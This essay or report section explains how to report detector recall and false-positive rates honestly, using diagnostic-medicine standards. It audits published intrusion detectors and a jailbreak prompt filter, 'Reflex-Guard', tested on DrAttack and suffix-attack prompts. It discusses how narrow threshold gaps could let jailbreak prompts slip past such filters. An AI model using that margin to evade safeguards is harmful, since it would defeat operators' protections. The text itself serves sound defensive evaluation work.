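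A report that claims 100% recall should give the number of successful attacks in the test, since without it the claim could rest on a single attack. It should also give the number of templates or objectives behind those attacks. From the number of attacks (n) alone, a reader can calculate a 95% lower bound on recall, which is 0.05^(1/n) for a perfect result, but this is a best case because it assumes the attacks are independent.

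### How the team chose the threshold and the detector

If a report doesn't say when the team chose its threshold, or on which data, the reader can't tell whether the recall estimate is optimistic. Even the lower bound may be too high, because the team may have tried several recall targets before settling on one.

The threshold a paper describes can also differ from the one its code uses. MAGIC's paper describes a threshold based on the false-positive rate for harmless activity, but Moon and colleagues found that the released code chooses the threshold to reach a target recall on the test data. Rerunning the code would not reveal the problem, because the released model reproduces the published result. Moon and colleagues did not measure how MAGIC would perform with the threshold its paper describes.

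Reports often leave out how many versions of a detector the team tried. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at several points in training and pick one to evaluate. For two of the audited detectors, Orthrus and Velox, the developers used the test's attack labels to pick it. To measure the effect, Moon and colleagues trained each detector 40 times on each of two recordings from exercises by DARPA, a US defence research agency. They evaluated seven checkpoints from each run and compared picking the one that scored best on the labelled test with always picking the last. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds part of every attack campaign with few false alarms.

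| Recording and detector | Best checkpoint by test labels | Last checkpoint | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS, Orthrus | 0.526 | 0.280 | 0.245 (0.178–0.323) |
| CADETS, Velox | 0.334 | 0.179 | 0.155 (0.108–0.201) |
| THEIA, Orthrus | 0.565 | 0.274 | 0.292 (0.218–0.369) |
| THEIA, Velox | 0.755 | 0.423 | 0.331 (0.239–0.426) |

Using the test labels roughly doubled the score each time. It did not change which detector came first on either recording, but a reader would have badly overestimated how good the winner was.

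Most of the gain came from finding the checkpoint that suited each model on that particular test, rather than from stopping training at a generally better point. When Moon and colleagues chose each model's checkpoint by what had worked best for the other 39, average scores were within 0.04 of those for the last checkpoint. They do not estimate how much of the gain would carry over to a new computer. The four cases in the table also seem unusually sensitive to the choice of checkpoint. Across 30 combinations of detector and recording, the last checkpoint scored lower in 26, but the median drop was only 0.032.

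The score in this experiment is not recall at a threshold, so the sizes don't apply to a claim of perfect recall. The reader can still allow for selection, but only if the report gives the number of candidates. If the red team in the running example had kept the best of seven checkpoints, each with a pre-set threshold, dividing the 5% error rate by seven would reduce the lower bound on recall for 20 of 20 attacks caught from 86% to 78%.

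### Clean data and a frozen test

A false-positive rate means little unless the reader knows where the clean data came from, how many items it contained, and whether the rate is per call, per run or per task. The rate also has to be measured at the same threshold as the recall.

The amount of clean data matters most when a team uses it to set the threshold. Several of the intrusion detectors flag anything that scores higher than every item in a clean validation period. A new clean item from the same source exceeds the highest of N scores with probability 1/(N + 1), so a shorter validation period leads to more false alarms. When Moon and colleagues set one trained model's threshold on random samples from its validation day instead of the whole day, the median number of false positives on the same test rose from 2 to 464.

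The report should also state what happens after a flag. Korevaar and colleagues describe a medical test that catches 99.9% of cases but clears only 30% of healthy people. The test would be a poor basis for surgery, but it could be useful for deciding who needs further tests, because it would spare 30% of healthy people those tests and miss one case in 1,000.

Last, the reader should check whether the paper reports a test on new attacks with the threshold frozen. Without one, the reader has no evidence that the detector has caught any attack that wasn't used to set its threshold. If there is one, the reader should check how many attacks it used, which families they came from and when the team collected them.

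A company may object that answering all these questions would help attackers. It can reasonably withhold the attack texts and perhaps the threshold for that reason, but the objection is a weak reason to withhold the number of attacks, the number of templates or the date the team froze the threshold.

### What diagnostic medicine already asks for

Medical researchers have had a reporting standard for the same problem since 2003. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that every report on a diagnostic test's accuracy should include. Under one item, researchers should define each cutoff, explain it, and say whether they fixed it in advance ("pre-specified") or found it in the data ("exploratory"). *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics*, a version for root-canal research, explains that this matters because an exploratory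 cutoff that maximises performance may overstate accuracy.

STARD includes the same item for the cutoffs of the reference standard, the method that establishes who is really ill. In a detector paper, the reference standard is the rule for deciding which attacks succeeded. Other items cover the planned sample size and the reason for it, the treatment of unclear results, confidence intervals, and a table comparing the test's results with the true condition.

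For a detector, that table has four counts: successful attacks flagged and missed, and clean runs flagged and passed. Detector papers often give only percentages. If a paper gave the four counts for every threshold it mentions, readers could calculate their own bounds and notice inconsistent figures. Papers that used the STARD wording would also add the word "exploratory" to many results they now report only as "100% recall".

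STARD-AI, an extension of STARD for artificial intelligence, appeared in 2025. Kachmar, Mikhlin and colleagues (2026) write in *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* that it covers the model's version, the division of the data and the step from the algorithm's output to a decision. They also stress that complete reporting is different from good design. Researchers who choose a threshold after seeing the results and disclose this follow STARD, but the recall they report is still too high on average.

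Reviewers judge the design with a separate tool, QUADAS. The *QUADAS-2 Evaluation Form* includes the question "If a threshold was used, was it pre‐specified?", which the reviewer answers with yes, no or unclear. That answer alone can decide a rating. *Procalcitonin for the diagnosis of postoperative bacterial infection after adult cardiac surgery* reviews eleven studies of a blood marker. None had pre-specified a threshold, so the reviewers rated all of them at high risk of bias for the test. A high-risk rating is a reason to trust a figure less, but it doesn't prove the figure wrong, and the reviewers still included ten of the eleven studies in their combined analysis.

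The University of Bristol now recommends QUADAS-3, a newer version released in February 2026. Reviewers using it rate each accuracy estimate separately instead of rating the whole study at once. This suits detector papers, which often mix results at a default threshold with results at thresholds found later. *Diagnostic Accuracy of VE1 Immunohistochemistry for BRAF p.V600E in Colorectal Carcinoma*, an early review using QUADAS-3, rated 13 of 28 estimates at high risk of bias for the test and lists post hoc or incompletely defined thresholds among the main concerns.

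Asking whether the threshold was set in advance checks for bias but not for too small a sample. A detector that catches five of five attacks at a pre-set threshold passes this check, even though the lower bound on its recall is only 55%.

Publishing a checklist also improves reporting only a little. Bossuyt and colleagues cite evaluations in which reports included an average of only 1.4 more items after the 2003 version of the STARD checklist. Fewer than 20% of the 114 *European Radiology* studies examined in *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* reported how they had planned their sample size or gave the table of counts. Detector papers would probably improve faster if conferences and buyers refused claims without the counts.

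### An audit of Reflex-Guard

By default, *Reflex-Guard*, the prompt filter described earlier, blocks prompts that score at least 0.25. At that threshold it caught none of 60 DrAttack prompts, so the researchers tried lower thresholds. A threshold of 0.03 caught all 60, and they recommend it when an operator suspects this type of attack.

The researchers did not send these 60 attempted attacks to a chatbot to see which would work, so recall on successful attacks is unknown. They also don't say how many templates or underlying requests the 60 came from. The scores have a standard deviation of only 0.008, which fits a set built from a few similar templates, although scores close to zero have little room to vary.

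The paper describes no separate data for the threshold search, which appears to have used the same 60 prompts that produced the 100% figure. If so, 0.03 is a retrospective threshold. If the prompts are independent and the plan was to set a threshold that caught them all, the 95% lower confidence bound on recall is 0.05^(1/60), or 95.1%, and recall on new DrAttack prompts averages 60/61, or 98.4%. If the prompts came from ten templates and the filter catches either all or none of the prompts from each template, the bound is 74%. With three templates, it is 37%. Uncertainty about the templates therefore matters far more than any optimism from choosing the threshold afterward, which averages 1.6 points.

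The filter also caught all 60 prompts with a machine-optimised suffix, using the default threshold of 0.25. The researchers say they had set that threshold on validation data, so the 100% is a fair estimate for prompts of that kind, with the same lower bound of 95.1%. A QUADAS-3 reviewer could rate the two results differently, even though both are 60 of 60.

The choice of classifier is a minor concern. The researchers compared seven classifiers and kept the one with the best results on their main test, which did not include the DrAttack prompts. Choosing it this way could slightly inflate its recall on that test, but the runner-up was only 0.1 points behind.

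The bigger problem is that the paper's figures for harmless prompts seem to conflict. According to the paper, none of 2,000 harmless prompts scored above 0.027, so the filter flagged none of them at a threshold of 0.03. That would put the 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate at 0.15%. But the paper also gives the same classifier a precision of 95.2% and a recall of 95.9% at a threshold of 0.25. If the test set had equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, those figures imply that the filter flagged about 4.8% of the harmless ones. If it had 2,568 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts, as the paper says, the filter flagged about 6.2% of the harmless ones, or 124 prompts.

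Lowering a threshold can't reduce the number of flags, so the false-positive rate at 0.03 must be at least as high as at 0.25. All the harmless prompts came from one collection, and chance can't explain the difference between 0 of 2,000 and 5%. On a million harmless prompts, 0 of 2,000 would mean at most about 1,500 false alarms, and 5% would mean at least 48,000. The paper doesn't give enough information to tell which figure is right.

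Other figures also conflict. The text places most DrAttack scores between 0.019 and 0.023, which a threshold of 0.03 would miss. The reported average of 0.05 fits the results of the threshold search, so the range may be the mistake. Recall on general harmful prompts at the default threshold is 95.9% in one place and 99.1% in another. The text also reports that this recall falls from 99.1% to 98.7% as the threshold drops, which is impossible on a fixed set of prompts. A file with the 2,060 scores would resolve the conflicts about DrAttack and the clean prompts.

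Even if the zero is correct, it was measured on harmless prompts from the same collection that supplied the harmless training examples. The researchers suggest using a threshold of 0.03 only for prompts with signs of DrAttack, such as phrases about research or education, and keeping 0.25 for the rest. The paper doesn't report the false-positive rate that would then matter, which is the rate on honest prompts from researchers and teachers.

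This two-threshold rule's recall also differs from the recall in the threshold search. The filter catches no DrAttack prompts at 0.25, so the rule can catch only those that the phrase check recognises. If the check recognises 70% of them, the rule's recall on them can't exceed 70%. The paper doesn't report how many of the 60 DrAttack prompts the check recognised.

Nobody has reported testing the 0.03 threshold on new DrAttack prompts. It could easily miss some of them, because it sits in a narrow gap between the harmless scores and the attack scores. The highest harmless score was 0.027, and 15 of the 60 attacks scored between 0.03 and 0.04. If retraining lowered every attack score by 0.01, the filter would miss a quarter of the attacks.

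The paper therefore shows only that a threshold chosen afterwards caught 60 of 60 DrAttack prompts, which gives a lower bound on recall of 95% at best. It doesn't establish the recommended rule's recall or the false-positive rate at 0.03.

### Reporting a high-recall result fairly

The red team in the running example could write "our detector catches 100% of successful attacks". That would be true of its 20 successes and would tell a buyer almost nothing. Suppose the 20 came from five templates, the lowest of them scored 1.17, which is typical for this detector, and the team had decided in advance to use the lowest score as its threshold. One sentence can then hold everything a reader needs to judge the result:

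> "We tried only one detector. After seeing which 20 of our 400 attack attempts had succeeded, we set the threshold at their lowest score (1.17), as we had planned. At that threshold, the detector flags all 20 successful attacks and 242 of 2,000 clean runs of the same agent (12%). The 95% lower bound on recall is 86% if the attacks are independent, but they came from five templates, and counting each template once lowers the bound to 55%. We have not yet tested the threshold on new attacks."
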